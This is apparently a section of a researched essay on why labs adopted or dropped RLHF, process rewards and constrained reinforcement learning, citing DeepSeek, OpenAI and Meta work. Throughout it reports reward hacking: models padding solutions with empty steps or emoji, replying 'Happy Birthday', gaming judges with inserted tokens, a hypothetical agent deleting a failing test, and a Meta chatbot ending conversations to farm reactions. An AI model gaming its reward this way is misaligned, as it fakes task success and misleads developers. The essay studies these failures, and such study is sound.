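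The evidence for Anthropic is less direct. The 2022 paper shows only that AI feedback worked on research models. Leike's later account of synthetic data for reward modelling suggests that Anthropic uses something similar in production, but he didn't describe how the company made the data. Anthropic has also trained models on documents about its constitution, but this is a separate use of the text and involves no judge.

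The best evidence that labs use rubrics is Microsoft AI's recipe. Researchers have kept developing the method, for instance in *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), but their papers don't show how many other labs use it.

### Would labs have adopted RLHF anyway?

In January 2023, two months after the release of ChatGPT, Paul Christiano's *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* defended his early work on RLHF against people who thought it had done harm by making AI more profitable. Christiano argued that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now", since training on good examples worked nearly as well, and that other people would have developed it anyway as it became more valuable.

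Oliver Habryka disagreed in the comments. He thought RLHF was almost the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that it had removed an obstacle to selling language models. Earlier chatbots had embarrassed their makers with offensive remarks, and RLHF let developers control such behaviour in detail, whereas he expected good examples to be much harder to produce. He estimated that ChatGPT had done as much for AI development as about $10 billion of investment, and gave RLHF most of the credit.

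Christiano attributed ChatGPT's success mainly to its free and convenient chat interface, and to how little the public knew about the progress since GPT-3. The underlying model had also improved a great deal. He thought a chatbot trained only on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect.

OpenAI had released two closely related models. One commenter explained that text-davinci-002 learned by imitating outputs that human reviewers had rated highly, and text-davinci-003 by reinforcement learning against a reward model. Christiano had seen comparisons that suggested a real but modest difference. The InstructGPT results support Habryka's view more, because contractors preferred the final model to a fine-tuned one of the same size 73% of the time. But that fine-tuned model had learned mainly from answers written by contractors. Imitating the best of a model's own outputs may work better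 than that, so the 73% could overstate what reinforcement learning added.

Habryka later cited Sydney, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which had been hostile to users, as an example of what a company gets without RLHF, and called it economically unviable. If he was right about how Microsoft had trained it, Sydney is good evidence that average scores on ordinary questions understate RLHF's commercial value, because a company also cares about the worst things its chatbot says. But his account of the training relied on another commenter's guess.

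They also disagreed about whether RLHF would have arrived without its early advocates. Christiano pointed out that John Schulman, whose team had built ChatGPT, was a reinforcement learning specialist who would probably have tried something similar. Habryka replied that Schulman was himself motivated by safety. He wanted to see labs without ties to Christiano's group develop RLHF independently, and said that no lab focused on capabilities had done so apart from Anthropic, which shared many of the same people. DeepMind had applied RLHF to a chat model called Sparrow in 2022. But Geoffrey Irving, who had led OpenAI's early work on applying the method to language models, had moved to DeepMind by then, so Sparrow isn't clear evidence of independent development either.

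After Habryka explained that he was counting total AI investment of $200 billion to $500 billion a year, Christiano was willing to accept that ChatGPT might have added $10 billion. This didn't settle how much of ChatGPT's success was due to RLHF.

Both sides were comparing RLHF with another method that supplies a training signal, since good dialogues and highly rated outputs are both labels. If Christiano was right that imitation worked nearly as well as RLHF, that weakens the narrow version of the necessity claim but not the wider one.

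### A training signal or a better product?

The successful cases can't show whether labs adopted these methods because they supplied a training signal or because they improved the product, since the methods did both. InstructGPT followed instructions, and OpenAI's customers preferred it. Rule-based rewards reduced needless refusals and the need for human labels. The GPT-5 reward made answers more helpful. If both explanations make adoption equally likely, these cases don't favour either one. The cases are also in this section because they succeeded, so they can't show how often labs did not adopt a method that supplied a reward.

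Some details support the product explanation. Ouyang and colleagues told contractors ranking answers for training to put helpfulness first, even if a user asked for something harmful. Truthfulness and harmlessness took priority only in the final evaluations. When told to be toxic, InstructGPT was more toxic than GPT-3. So the version of RLHF that OpenAI first brought to its customers mostly made models follow instructions.

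The availability of a reward also can't by itself explain when the method was adopted. The reward was available in 2017, and Christiano tried the method on language models that year, but the results weren't promising enough to scale up. OpenAI's team completed its first project of this kind in 2019, and a later one looked ready for production. Better language models and paying customers are more plausible reasons for the timing, though some of the delay was the time it took to build the necessary software.

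The hypothesis also cannot explain why OpenAI moved part of its safety training from human comparisons to rules, because both supply a reward. Mu and colleagues give practical reasons for the change. In one experiment, some contractors had favoured answers that gave users at risk of self-harm the number of an American suicide hotline, which would not have helped people in other countries. Fixing such a problem with human data often means collecting new labels, whereas with rule-based rewards staff can change a rule.

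## Why were process rewards dropped, and have they come back?

In RLHF and most of its successors, a model gets one score for a complete answer. A process reward scores each intermediate step of a solution. Researchers at DeepMind and OpenAI developed process rewards for language models partly as a safety measure, and by 2023 they had a scoring model, labelled data and good test results. Yet DeepSeek rejected process rewards for its R1 model in 2025, so they are a useful test of the claim that labs adopt any method that supplies a training signal.

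### Rewarding the reasoning as well as the answer

An outcome reward depends only on the final result, so a model can earn it with faulty reasoning. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from a model that DeepMind trained only on whether its answers were right. The problem was to find how many face masks a man uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. The model correctly worked out that he uses 6 masks a day, then wrote that he "goes out 6 face masks every day", and still reached the right total of 12. A process reward can mark down the nonsensical step even though the final answer is right.

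The safety concern is about tasks where a bad method produces a good-looking result, rather than school maths problems, where a garbled sentence does little harm. Uesato and colleagues imagine an assistant trained to maximise its users' overall satisfaction. It might steer people towards preferences that are easier to satisfy, because their later ratings count towards its reward. If people judge each action on its own merits, the action's effect on later ratings doesn't change its reward, so training doesn't encourage the model to seek that effect. The incentive returns if they wait and score the action by how things turn out.

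Process rewards also favour reasoning that people can follow, but somebody has to understand the task well enough to judge the steps. In chip design, for example, a program can optimise a layout for power use and area even if nobody knows what a good intermediate step looks like.

### Ranking answers and training on the scores

A process reward model can rank answers from a finished model, or it can supply the reward during training. The early successes came mostly from ranking.

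Uesato and colleagues worked with a 70-billion-parameter language model on grade-school math word problems. Annotators read 1,560 of the model's solutions and marked the first step with a major mistake. Steps before that one counted as correct and the rest as incorrect, which gave 9,856 labels for training a process reward model. The team also trained an outcome reward model, which estimates after each step whether the final answer will be right. It needs no human judgements of steps, because a program can check the final answer against the known one.

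For ranking, the language model wrote 96 solutions to each problem. A majority vote among them gave the wrong answer 22.3% of the time. Weighting the votes by the process reward model's scores reduced this to 14.1%. Among problems answered correctly, the share whose solution had at least one faulty step fell from 11.4% to 3.5%.

To create training data, the team sampled 96 versions of each step from the language model, kept the one the process reward model scored highest, and continued the solution from there. They then fine-tuned the language model on the finished solutions. The table compares this method with two other ways of training the same model, which had already learned to imitate human solutions.

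| Further training | Wrong answers, one attempt | Wrong answers, 96 attempts weighted by a reward model | Faulty reasoning behind correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.1% | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| On correct final answers | 35.0% | 14.2% | 3.7% |
| On outcome reward model's scores | 31.2% | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| On process reward model's scores | 34.4% | 12.9% | 3.8% |

The differences in the last column are too small to mean much, because annotators often disagreed about what counted as a mistake. With one attempt per problem, training on process rewards did barely better than training on final answers, and worse than training on the outcome reward model. The comparison slightly disadvantaged the process reward model, which was trained on far fewer labelled solutions.

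The outcome reward model also judged steps well. Its scores matched the human step labels 85% of the time, but matched the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that a model can recognise a sound step more easily than it can work out the answer internally. They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where bad steps rarely lead to right answers. So in the one field where researchers could easily test process rewards, a reward model trained on the much cheaper outcome labels already learned most of what step labels would have taught it.

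OpenAI followed with harder, competition-style problems and far more data. A team that included Karl Cobbe, Hunter Lightman and Jan Leike collected 800,000 human judgements of individual steps. They solved 78% of a sample of test problems by using the process reward model to choose among many solutions. The process reward model did better than an outcome reward model, and the gap widened as the number of solutions increased.

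OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) opens by describing a model trained with a reward for each correct step, but the comparison it reports is a ranking test. Process supervision had a negative alignment tax, at least in mathematics, because the safer method also gave better results, and OpenAI thought this could increase adoption. Process rewards therefore had a favourable start, with a training signal, a safety argument and a performance advantage.

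### DeepSeek's objections

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists process reward models among its developers' unsuccessful attempts and explains what went wrong.

One difficulty was deciding what counts as a step. A line of algebra is an obvious step, but much reasoning doesn't divide so neatly. For example, a model may weigh two approaches in a paragraph, try one, and abandon it halfway through.

Process rewards also need a label for each step. People can't label steps on the scale that training requires, and DeepSeek warned that automatic labels may not be good enough. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, used a common automatic method. They had a model finish each partial solution eight times, and labelled the latest step correct if any attempt reached the right answer. If a step contains a mistake but the model recovers from it in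 10% of attempts, the chance that at least one of eight attempts succeeds is $1-0.9^8$, so the method has a 57% chance of labelling the bad step correct.

DeepSeek's last objection was that a model-based process reward "inevitably leads to reward hacking". Developers can retrain the reward model as the language model learns to exploit it, but this takes more computing power and complicates the training run. The team accepted that process reward models are good at ranking answers and guiding a search, but in its experiments the advantages in large-scale reinforcement learning were too small to justify the extra computation. It gave no figures for this comparison, and added that its failures didn't prove the approach couldn't work.

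The objection to hacking applied to more than process rewards. For reasoning tasks, DeepSeek avoided every reward that came from a neural network, including outcome reward models. Its choice therefore combined two distinctions that are easy to confuse:

| | A program checks it | A trained model scores it |
|---|---|---|
| **Final result** | Correct answer or passed tests | Outcome reward model |
| **Each step** | Programmatic check of a step | Process reward model |

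R1's reasoning rewards came from a program that checked the final answer, while the best-known process rewards come from a trained judge that scores the steps. R1's success can't establish by itself that process rewards are easier to hack than outcome rewards, because DeepSeek changed both what gave the reward and what was rewarded. *Putting on the Thinking Hats* (2025), a survey of ways to train reasoning models, nonetheless takes that success as evidence for the claim.

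Other parts of the R1 recipe suggest that DeepSeek worried mainly about using a trained model as the judge. It did reward one property of the reasoning, its use of the intended language, even though this slightly reduced performance. DeepSeek could calculate that reward by counting words, without a trained model. For general requests, which have no answer to check, it used learned reward models for helpfulness and safety. But it introduced the preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training on them risked reward hacking.

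### How models exploit step scores

Experiments by other researchers explain why a scorer that ranks answers well can still fail as a reward. In ranking, the scorer is applied to answers from a model that has never trained against it, whereas reinforcement learning keeps pushing the model towards answers the scorer overrates.

Gao and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on mathematics problems. Before training, it solved 24.9% of a test set. A reward for correct final answers raised this to 30.6%, and adding an outcome reward model made no difference. Adding a process reward lowered it to 11.2% after one pass through the data.

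The model had learned to write many short, useless steps, some only a word or an emoji. In the team's setup, a correct answer was worth 5 points and each step could earn up to 1. Six useless steps scoring 0.95 each would therefore earn 5.7 points, more than a correct answer, and one response earned 146 points this way.

The team tried two repairs. If $p_k$ is the process reward model's score for step $k$, the "Clip" version replaces it with

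$$r_k=\min(p_k-\eta,\ 0)$$

where $\eta$ is a threshold. With a threshold of 0.7, a step scored 0.9 earns nothing and a step scored 0.2 loses half a point, so the model can avoid penalties for bad steps but can't profit from adding good ones. The "Delta" version pays the difference between neighbouring scores, $p_k-p_{k+1}$, except at the end of the solution, where the second-to-last step earns its own score and the last step earns nothing. For four steps scored 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, the rewards are 0.1, 0.1, 0.7 and 0. They add up to 0.9, the score of the first step, and extra steps can't raise that total.

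With both repairs, the model solved 31.4% of the problems, an improvement of less than one percentage point over the final-answer reward alone. The repaired reward also helped most of the larger and more specialised models the team tried. So the signal contained some useful information, but a lab would have had to train a second model and redesign its reward for a small gain.

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, blamed adding up the step scores. Suppose one solution has two good steps and a serious mistake, scored 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, and another has two decent steps, both scored 0.8. The sums are 1.9 and 1.6, so training favours the solution with the mistake. Using each solution's lowest score instead gives 0.1 and 0.8, which reverses the order. Researchers also often use the lowest score when ranking solutions with process reward models, and it suits mathematics, where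 one wrong step can ruin a proof.

Their method, called PURE, approximates the minimum by reweighting the scores before adding them:

$$r_i^{*}=\frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_i$$

A small value of $T$ puts nearly all the weight on the worst step. With $T=0.1$, the value they used, the transformed scores add up to about 0.10 for the solution with the mistake and 0.80 for the other. The rest of the training code can stay the same.

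With ordinary sums, a model specialised in mathematics collapsed after 25 steps. It had learned to write introductory thinking, which the reward model scored highly, without solving the problem. By step 80, its average over five benchmarks had fallen to about 30, from 39.5 before training. With the minimum, training stayed stable for more than 200 steps, and the best saved version averaged 49.3, slightly above the 48.3 from checking final answers. Runs that used process rewards needed about 30% as many training steps to reach a given accuracy as runs that checked final answers.

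Hacking still appeared at around training step 270, when the model began to reply with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. The reward model scored each solution step without seeing later ones, so it couldn't detect that no solution followed. Cheng and colleagues found this hacking in every run that relied on process rewards alone.

The remedy was to supply known answers for 800 of the 8,000 training problems and reward correct answers on those. This prevented the hacking and raised the average to 53.3. Nearly all of the gain over checking answers alone came from one benchmark, on which accuracy rose from 60% to 82.5%. The other four improved by an average of about 0.6 points. Two other base models gained around 3 to 4 points overall, so the mixture probably helps, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

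Answer checks have weaknesses too. In another run, which combined them with doubled process rewards, the model began to write long, repetitive solutions that happened to end with the correct answer. The checker accepted them, and training collapsed within five updates.

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, tested how far a model could push two publicly available process reward models. They trained a small language model on problems from AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, with the process score as its only reward. They summarise the result as process rewards above 0.9 with accuracy below 4%. The two runs failed in different ways:

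| Process reward model | Reward after training | Accuracy | What the language model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.5 billion weights | Above 0.8 | 3–4% at its peak | Elaborate but flawed reasoning |
| Qwen, 7 billion weights | 1.0 | 0% | One sentence announcing that it would solve the problem step by step |

The team rephrased the trained model's answers without changing the mathematics, to test whether the reasoning in the Skywork run had improved at all. The average score fell from 0.641 to 0.472, while the untrained model scored 0.246. Style therefore accounted for 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%.

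The Qwen run shows the limits of using the minimum, since Tiwari and colleagues used the lowest step score as the reward. In the earlier example, using the minimum correctly ranked the solution with steps scored 0.8 and 0.8 higher. But a reply with a single harmless, empty step scored 0.95 would rank above both solutions. Using the minimum stops good steps from compensating for a bad one, but it doesn't require the model to make any progress.

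The small model could hardly solve AIME problems to begin with, so low accuracy alone can't be blamed on the process reward. The stronger evidence against the reward is that it rose to nearly its maximum while accuracy stayed near zero. A larger reward model may be harder to exploit. In a separate attack, the team searched for 100 tokens that would raise a flawed solution's score when added to it. The score from the smaller Skywork model rose from 0.24 to 0.95, but the score from the 7-billion-weight version never went above 0.35.

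### Did labs really drop them?

DeepSeek is the clearest case of a lab that tried process rewards and gave them up. Its researchers used a normalised version in their 2024 mathematics work. When Gao and colleagues tested that kind of normalisation, accuracy held up for two passes through the data but fell to 12.4% by the fifth. Microsoft AI's 2026 training recipe has no process reward model either.

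Outsiders know much less about the companies that keep their training recipes private. OpenAI published the best-known dataset of step labels, but that doesn't show whether it ever trained a released model on process rewards, or whether it still does. It is also unclear whether Anthropic and Google DeepMind have done so. Process rewards are therefore known to have been dropped only from recipes that developers have disclosed.

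Tiwari and colleagues describe process reward models as "rapidly becoming the backbone" of reasoning systems, which seems to contradict the idea that labs have abandoned them. This is partly because their description includes ranking and guided search, uses for which DeepSeek also thought the models worked well. A lab that uses a process reward model only to choose among finished answers hasn't absorbed the method in the sense used here, because the scores never update the language model.

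Even with this uncertainty, process rewards count against the sufficiency claim. They came with scores, labels and a loss function, yet at least one leading lab tried them and rejected them. The reason suggests that the hypothesis should also require a signal to stay accurate while a model is trained to maximise it. This condition isn't circular, because researchers can test it without knowing what labs decided, by training a model on the reward and checking whether a separate measure of quality rises with it.

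The condition can't be absolute, because labs use reward models fitted to human preferences even though these can also be hacked. They limit the damage by keeping the model close to its starting point, as OpenAI did with InstructGPT, or by training on the reward only briefly, as DeepSeek did with R1. Labs accept these imperfect reward models because no program can check whether a reply to a personal question is helpful. In mathematics and programming, DeepSeek could check the answer, so adding a process reward model took extra computation and was less reliable.

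### What has come back

If labs dropped process rewards because of the alternatives, process rewards should return where checking the final answer is impossible or gives too little information. Several newer methods fit that pattern, but each keeps only part of the original idea.

PRIME, which Ganqu Cui and colleagues introduced in 2025, gets rid of the step labels. It trains a reward model only on whether final answers are correct, but builds that model so that its overall score splits into a reward for every token:

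$$r_t=\beta\,\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

Here $\pi_\phi$ is a language model that serves as the reward model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed reference model, and $y_{<t}$ is the answer so far. With $\beta=0.1$, a token's reward is about 0.07 if the reward model gives it twice the probability that the reference model does, and about −0.07 if it gives it half. The token rewards add up to the score for the whole answer, and training adjusts the reward model so that this score predicts whether the answer is right.

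This deals with two of DeepSeek's objections. Every token gets a reward, so nobody has to define a step, and labeling takes no more work than checking the final answer. The developers can also keep updating the reward model on the language model's latest answers, which makes reward hacking harder. But Cheng and colleagues point out that such methods still depend heavily on checked final answers. In their comparison, a model trained with PRIME averaged 48.9, against 48.0 for one trained with a version of R1's recipe.

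PRIME gives feedback throughout a solution, so it is a process reward in form. But it does not serve the original safety purpose of process rewards, because no person or independent judge examines the reasoning, so a misleading step that reliably leads to the right answer will earn a high reward.

DeepSeekMath-V2, which DeepSeek released in November 2025, kept the part that PRIME left out. It writes mathematical proofs, which often have no final answer to check against a known one and can reach a true conclusion by invalid reasoning. DeepSeek had already acknowledged in *DeepSeek-R1* that its answer checks worked best for short, well-defined answers. For proofs, it trained a language model as a verifier. The verifier reads the whole proof, lists its problems and grades it 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it is broadly sound with minor errors, or 0 if it has a fatal flaw. The grade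 serves as a reward for the model that writes the proofs.

The verifier learned to match grades from human experts, but this left a loophole. It could give a flawed proof the correct grade of 0 while inventing the flaw. DeepSeek therefore trained another model to check whether the problems listed by the verifier were real and justified the grade. The verifier's reward, leaving out a check on formatting, was

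$$R=(1-|s'-s|)\times m$$

where $s'$ is the verifier's grade, $s$ is the expert's, and $m$ is the score from this second check. A correct grade with an invented justification has $s'=s$ but $m=0$, so it earns nothing. As the proof-writing model improved, DeepSeek also ran the verifier many times on difficult new proofs to produce more labels, and used them to retrain it. This is the kind of extra work that the R1 team had considered too expensive, and DeepSeek accepted it for a task where it had no cheap check.

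DeepSeekMath-V2 bases its reward on whether the reasoning in a proof is valid, which was the purpose of process rewards. But the whole proof gets a single grade, so by a strict definition the reward isn't a process reward. In this respect it resembles the rubric graders that labs use for open-ended answers. DeepSeekMath-V2 is still the best evidence that a lab has returned to the idea, because DeepSeek reused its data and reward method for V3.2-Speciale, a variant of the general-purpose model V3.2.

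Process rewards have returned in work on agents, which may take dozens of actions before anyone knows whether they have succeeded. A single reward at the end gives little information about which actions helped. Some papers from 2026 try to fill this gap, but the old difficulty with labels is worse for agents. One of these papers, *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, explains that it is often unclear whether a single action was correct, so researchers estimate this from the task's eventual outcome. *Beyond Pipelines* (2025), a survey of AI agents, still lists unclear definitions of a correct step, expensive or noisy labels, and reward hacking as the main obstacles.

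Some researchers respond by relying less on the trained judge. *VeriGate* (2026) warns against using process scores as the main reward and uses a verifier to control when step-level feedback applies. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* replaces the judge with a program. Each operation available to the model has declared input and output types, and the program checks every step against them. This method belongs in the bottom-left cell of the earlier table and needs no step labels. It should be much harder to hack than a neural network's score, but it can't determine whether a correctly formed step was sensible.

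Step rewards estimated from eventual success also lose the protection Uesato and colleagues hoped for. If a coding agent deletes a failing test and the task then counts as solved, a person judging the deletion on its own merits would mark it down. An estimate based on how often such actions lead to success would score it highly, and the agent would learn to delete the test sooner.

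## Why did constrained reinforcement learning not become standard?

A lab that wants a model to be both helpful and harmless has to decide how much harm it will accept in exchange for more help. One approach subtracts a penalty for harm from the reward, using a weight that developers choose in advance. Constrained reinforcement learning instead maximises the reward while keeping the average harm score below a set limit. Researchers at Peking University applied this method to a small language model in 2023, and Meta developed its own version a year later. But there is no good evidence that any lab routinely trains its released models this way.

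### A limit instead of a fixed penalty

The problem is to find

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}[R(x,y)]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[C(x,y)]\le d$$

where $R$ is the reward for helpfulness, $C$ is the cost and $d$ is the limit. Both averages are over the model's own answers to a set of prompts.

Suppose training can produce either of two policies, or ways for the model to answer. Policy A has an average reward of 10 and an average cost of 3, while policy B has an average reward of 8 and an average cost of 1. If the limit on average cost is 2, only B is allowed. With a fixed penalty weight $w$ instead of a limit, A scores $10-3w$ and B scores $8-w$, so B wins for any weight above 1. In this example, a fixed weight of 1.5 gives the same result as the constraint.

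Gradient updates can't obey a limit directly. The Lagrangian method turns the limit into a penalty whose weight changes during training:

$$\max_\theta\ \min_{\lambda\ge 0}\ \ \mathbb{E}[R]-\lambda\,\big(\mathbb{E}[C]-d\big)$$

The weight $\lambda$ is called the multiplier. Training alternates between updating the model and updating $\lambda$, for example with the rule

$$\ln\lambda_{k+1}=\ln\lambda_k+\alpha\,\lambda_k\,(\bar C_k-d)$$

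where $\bar C_k$ is the recent average cost and $\alpha$ is a step size. The multiplier rises while the model is over the limit and falls while it is under.

Policy A's cost is one point over the limit. Starting from $\lambda=0.5$ with $\alpha=0.04$, the multiplier needs about 25 updates to pass 1, and then policy B becomes better. But B's cost is one point under the limit, so the multiplier falls below 1 and A becomes better again. In this toy example, the model would keep switching between A and B. A real model changes more gradually, which dampens the swings, but the multiplier can still overshoot.

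### When a fixed weight fails

In this example, any weight above 1 gives the same answer as the constraint, but only while the rewards and costs stay the same. Suppose the team retrains its reward model and the new scores are twice as large, so A earns 20 and B earns 16. With a weight of 1.5, A now wins by 15.5 to 14.5, even though its cost is still 3 and the limit would still rule it out.

A fixed weight can also be too strict. If better training data reduces A's cost to 1.5, A meets the limit and is more helpful than B. But with a weight of 5, B still scores higher (3 to 2.5), so the lab would end up with a needlessly cautious model.

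Sometimes no fixed weight selects the most helpful policy that meets the limit. Suppose there is a third policy, C, with a reward of 8.5 and a cost of 2. Of the three policies, C is the most helpful one that meets the limit. But it beats A only if the weight is above 1.5, and it beats B only if the weight is below 0.5.

This failure disappears if training can blend policies. A model that followed A half the time and B the other half would have a reward of 9 and a cost of 2, which is better than C. A weight of 1 gives A, B and every blend of them the same score of 7, so it doesn't single out the half-and-half blend, but RLHF's usual penalty for moving away from the starting model breaks such ties. With that penalty, if training could reach every possible blend of answers, some fixed weight would lead to the same policy as the constraint, and the Lagrangian method would just be a way to find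 that weight automatically. Real networks and short training runs only approximate this ideal, so an adaptive weight might still do better.

### Safe RLHF

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2024) combined constrained reinforcement learning with RLHF. It first separated helpfulness from harmlessness, which ordinary preference labels mix together. Crowdworkers marked an answer as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as violence, privacy violations and self-harm. They then ranked answers to the same prompt once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. If someone asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed plan ranks higher for helpfulness and a refusal ranks higher for harmlessness. Crowdworkers agreed with each other 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% when giving a single overall preference.

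The helpfulness rankings trained an ordinary reward model. The harmlessness rankings and safety labels trained the cost model, whose loss for a pair of answers is

$$-\log\sigma(C_w-C_l)-\log\sigma(s_w C_w)-\log\sigma(s_l C_l)$$

Here $C_w$ is the cost of the more harmful answer and $C_l$ is the cost of the other. The sign $s$ is +1 for an answer labelled harmful and −1 for one labelled safe. The first term is the usual loss for comparisons. The other two push the costs of harmful answers above zero and the costs of safe answers below it.

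A limit needs this fixed zero point, and comparisons alone can't supply it, because they show only which of two answers is worse, and both might be safe. When the team trained a model on the comparisons alone, its scores matched the safety labels only 55.4% of the time, compared with 95.6% for the first cost model. Constrained training therefore needs safety labels, which an ordinary reward model does not.

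Ideally, every answer would have a cost below zero. Dai and colleagues considered this too hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average cost instead, to 0 in the first round of training and −3 in the next two. A model can meet such a limit and still give harmful answers. If nine answers in ten have a cost of −4 and the tenth is harmful, with a cost of +6, the average is −3.

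The team trained Alpaca-7B, a small open model, for three rounds. In each round, crowdworkers labelled new answers, and the team trained new reward and cost models before the reinforcement learning. Before the second and third rounds, researchers attacked the latest model and added the successful prompts to the data. On the team's own test set, the share of harmful responses fell from 53.08% for Alpaca-7B to 2.45% after the third round. In human evaluations, the model's Elo rating, a score based on head-to-head comparisons, rose by 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness.

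These gains came from the whole procedure, including the new labels and attacks, so they don't show how much the constraint contributed. A comparison between the adaptive multiplier and seven fixed weights is more informative. Fixed weights of 0.5 or less, or 5 or more, improved one goal at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 were more balanced but still did worse than the multiplier. The team tested nothing between 2 and 5, so a well-chosen fixed weight might have come closer. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the multiplier saves a search for the right weight than that it outperforms every fixed weight.

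### Meta's version drops the multiplier

The main sign of interest inside a large lab is Constrained Generative Policy Optimization (CGPO), which Xu, Helenowski and colleagues developed at Meta and described in *The Perfect Blend* (2024). They objected to combining objectives with the same weights for every request. For example, a mixture of 90% helpfulness and 10% harmlessness may suit ordinary questions but lead to risky answers to dangerous ones. They also avoided the Lagrangian multiplier because methods that adjust it during training need extensive tuning.

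In CGPO, a set of judges checks each answer. Some are programs that run code or compare a mathematical result with the known one, and others are language models that check for safety violations, false claims or needless refusals. The formal constraint requires every answer to pass all the judges that apply to it, which is much stricter than a limit on average cost.

One version of CGPO puts the verdict into the reward:

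$$R_{\text{cr}}=\begin{cases}\sigma\big(r(x,y)-r(x,\bar y)\big) & \text{if the answer passes every judge}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score and $\bar y$ is a baseline answer to the same prompt. An answer that scores one point above the baseline earns 0.73 if it passes and nothing if it fails. The training rule then subtracts the average reward, so failed answers become less likely. This is very close to the gate in Microsoft AI's later recipe.

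The other two versions use the judges to choose training examples. One fine-tunes the model on the best passing answer, and the other trains it to prefer that answer to the worst failing one.

CGPO still uses some fixed weights. It sorts prompts into tasks, such as general chat, reasoning and harmful requests, and gives each task its own reward model and judges. It then combines the updates from these tasks using weights that developers set beforehand.

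Xu and colleagues compared the three versions with two common methods, PPO and DPO, on the Llama 3.0 70B model. PPO is the reinforcement learning algorithm that Safe RLHF also used, and DPO trains directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a reward model.

| Training method | Safety violations | Needless refusals | Programming problems solved without examples |
|---|---|---|---|
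| PPO | 3% | 12% | 0.6% |
| DPO | 2% | 17% | 59% |
| CGPO, no reward for failed answers | 5% | 4% | 76% |
| CGPO, fine-tuning on the best passing answer | 2% | 12% | 70% |
| CGPO, passing answers against failing ones | 1% | 24% | 57% |

The programming results are for HumanEval, one of the two coding benchmarks. PPO's collapse on it was a case of reward hacking. When the team removed all the judges from the first version of CGPO, its coding performance also fell sharply, after about 180 training steps.

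CGPO did less for safety. The version that gave failed answers no reward broke the safety rules more often than PPO, though it refused far fewer harmless requests. The version with the fewest violations refused about a quarter of harmless requests. The version that fine-tuned on the best passing answer was the only one at least as good as both PPO and DPO on both measures, and its advantage was small. These results would have given Meta a better reason to adopt the judges for programming than for safety.

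### Did CGPO reach a released model?

The best evidence comes from a live test of Meta's chatbot. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used a variant of CGPO, which several of them had also worked on, to train three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. They added a reward model that predicts whether a user will react to a message with a heart, and tested each version on at least a million prompts from Meta AI users.

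Han and colleagues combined the objectives with fixed weights. In all three versions, helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, while the weight on heart reactions was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. The highest weight increased heart reactions by 28%, but the model also learned to end conversations for no reason. The share of its responses containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%. They suggested that a future version could pursue heart reactions only while the helpfulness score stayed high. So in the known test closest to a product, Meta used CGPO's training method but left out a constraint that might have prevented the problem. The test is not evidence that Meta released any of the three models.

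Other Meta papers show that people at the company knew about CGPO, but not that they used it routinely. *LlamaRL* (2025), which describes the company's software for large-scale reinforcement learning, mentions CGPO as an example of why such software has to handle several reward models and judges at once.

However, Meta did release models that it seems to have trained without constrained reinforcement learning. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind Meta's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. For reinforcement learning, the team first used an online form of DPO, then switched to GRPO because it increased user engagement. For safety, they filtered data, included safety examples in fine-tuning and DPO, and automatically blocked unsafe prompts and replies. Each new model also had to pass automated tests and red teaming before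 release. The training objective in the paper has no cost constraint. Meta may train its main assistant differently, but a paper this detailed would probably have included a constraint if the team had used one.

### The reasons for limited use

One common complaint is that constrained reinforcement learning requires training too many models. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF has to train a reward model, a cost model and the language model itself, which takes a lot of memory and computation. To reduce both, it proposes a form of DPO with a Lagrange multiplier. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) also keeps the multiplier but doesn't fit reward models.

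The memory needed for a cost model seems a weak explanation for a large lab's choice. According to the LlamaRL paper, training Meta's model with 405 billion weights using PPO requires at least 512 high-end chips. The reward model might have only 8 billion weights, so a cost model of the same size would add little. Labs already run several reward models or judges at once, as Han and colleagues did. Dai and colleagues spent about $70,000 on labels and $120,000 on training equipment, which is a serious expense for a university group but a minor one for Meta.

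The difficulty of tuning the multiplier is a more plausible obstacle. Dai and colleagues changed its starting value and the cost limit after the first round, and quadrupled its step size. A lab would have to repeat such tuning as its models and data changed, and a multiplier that overshoots could spoil an expensive run. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) addresses this by replacing the adaptive multiplier with a fixed penalty. This may make training steadier, but it gives up the automatic adjustment that made Safe RLHF attractive.

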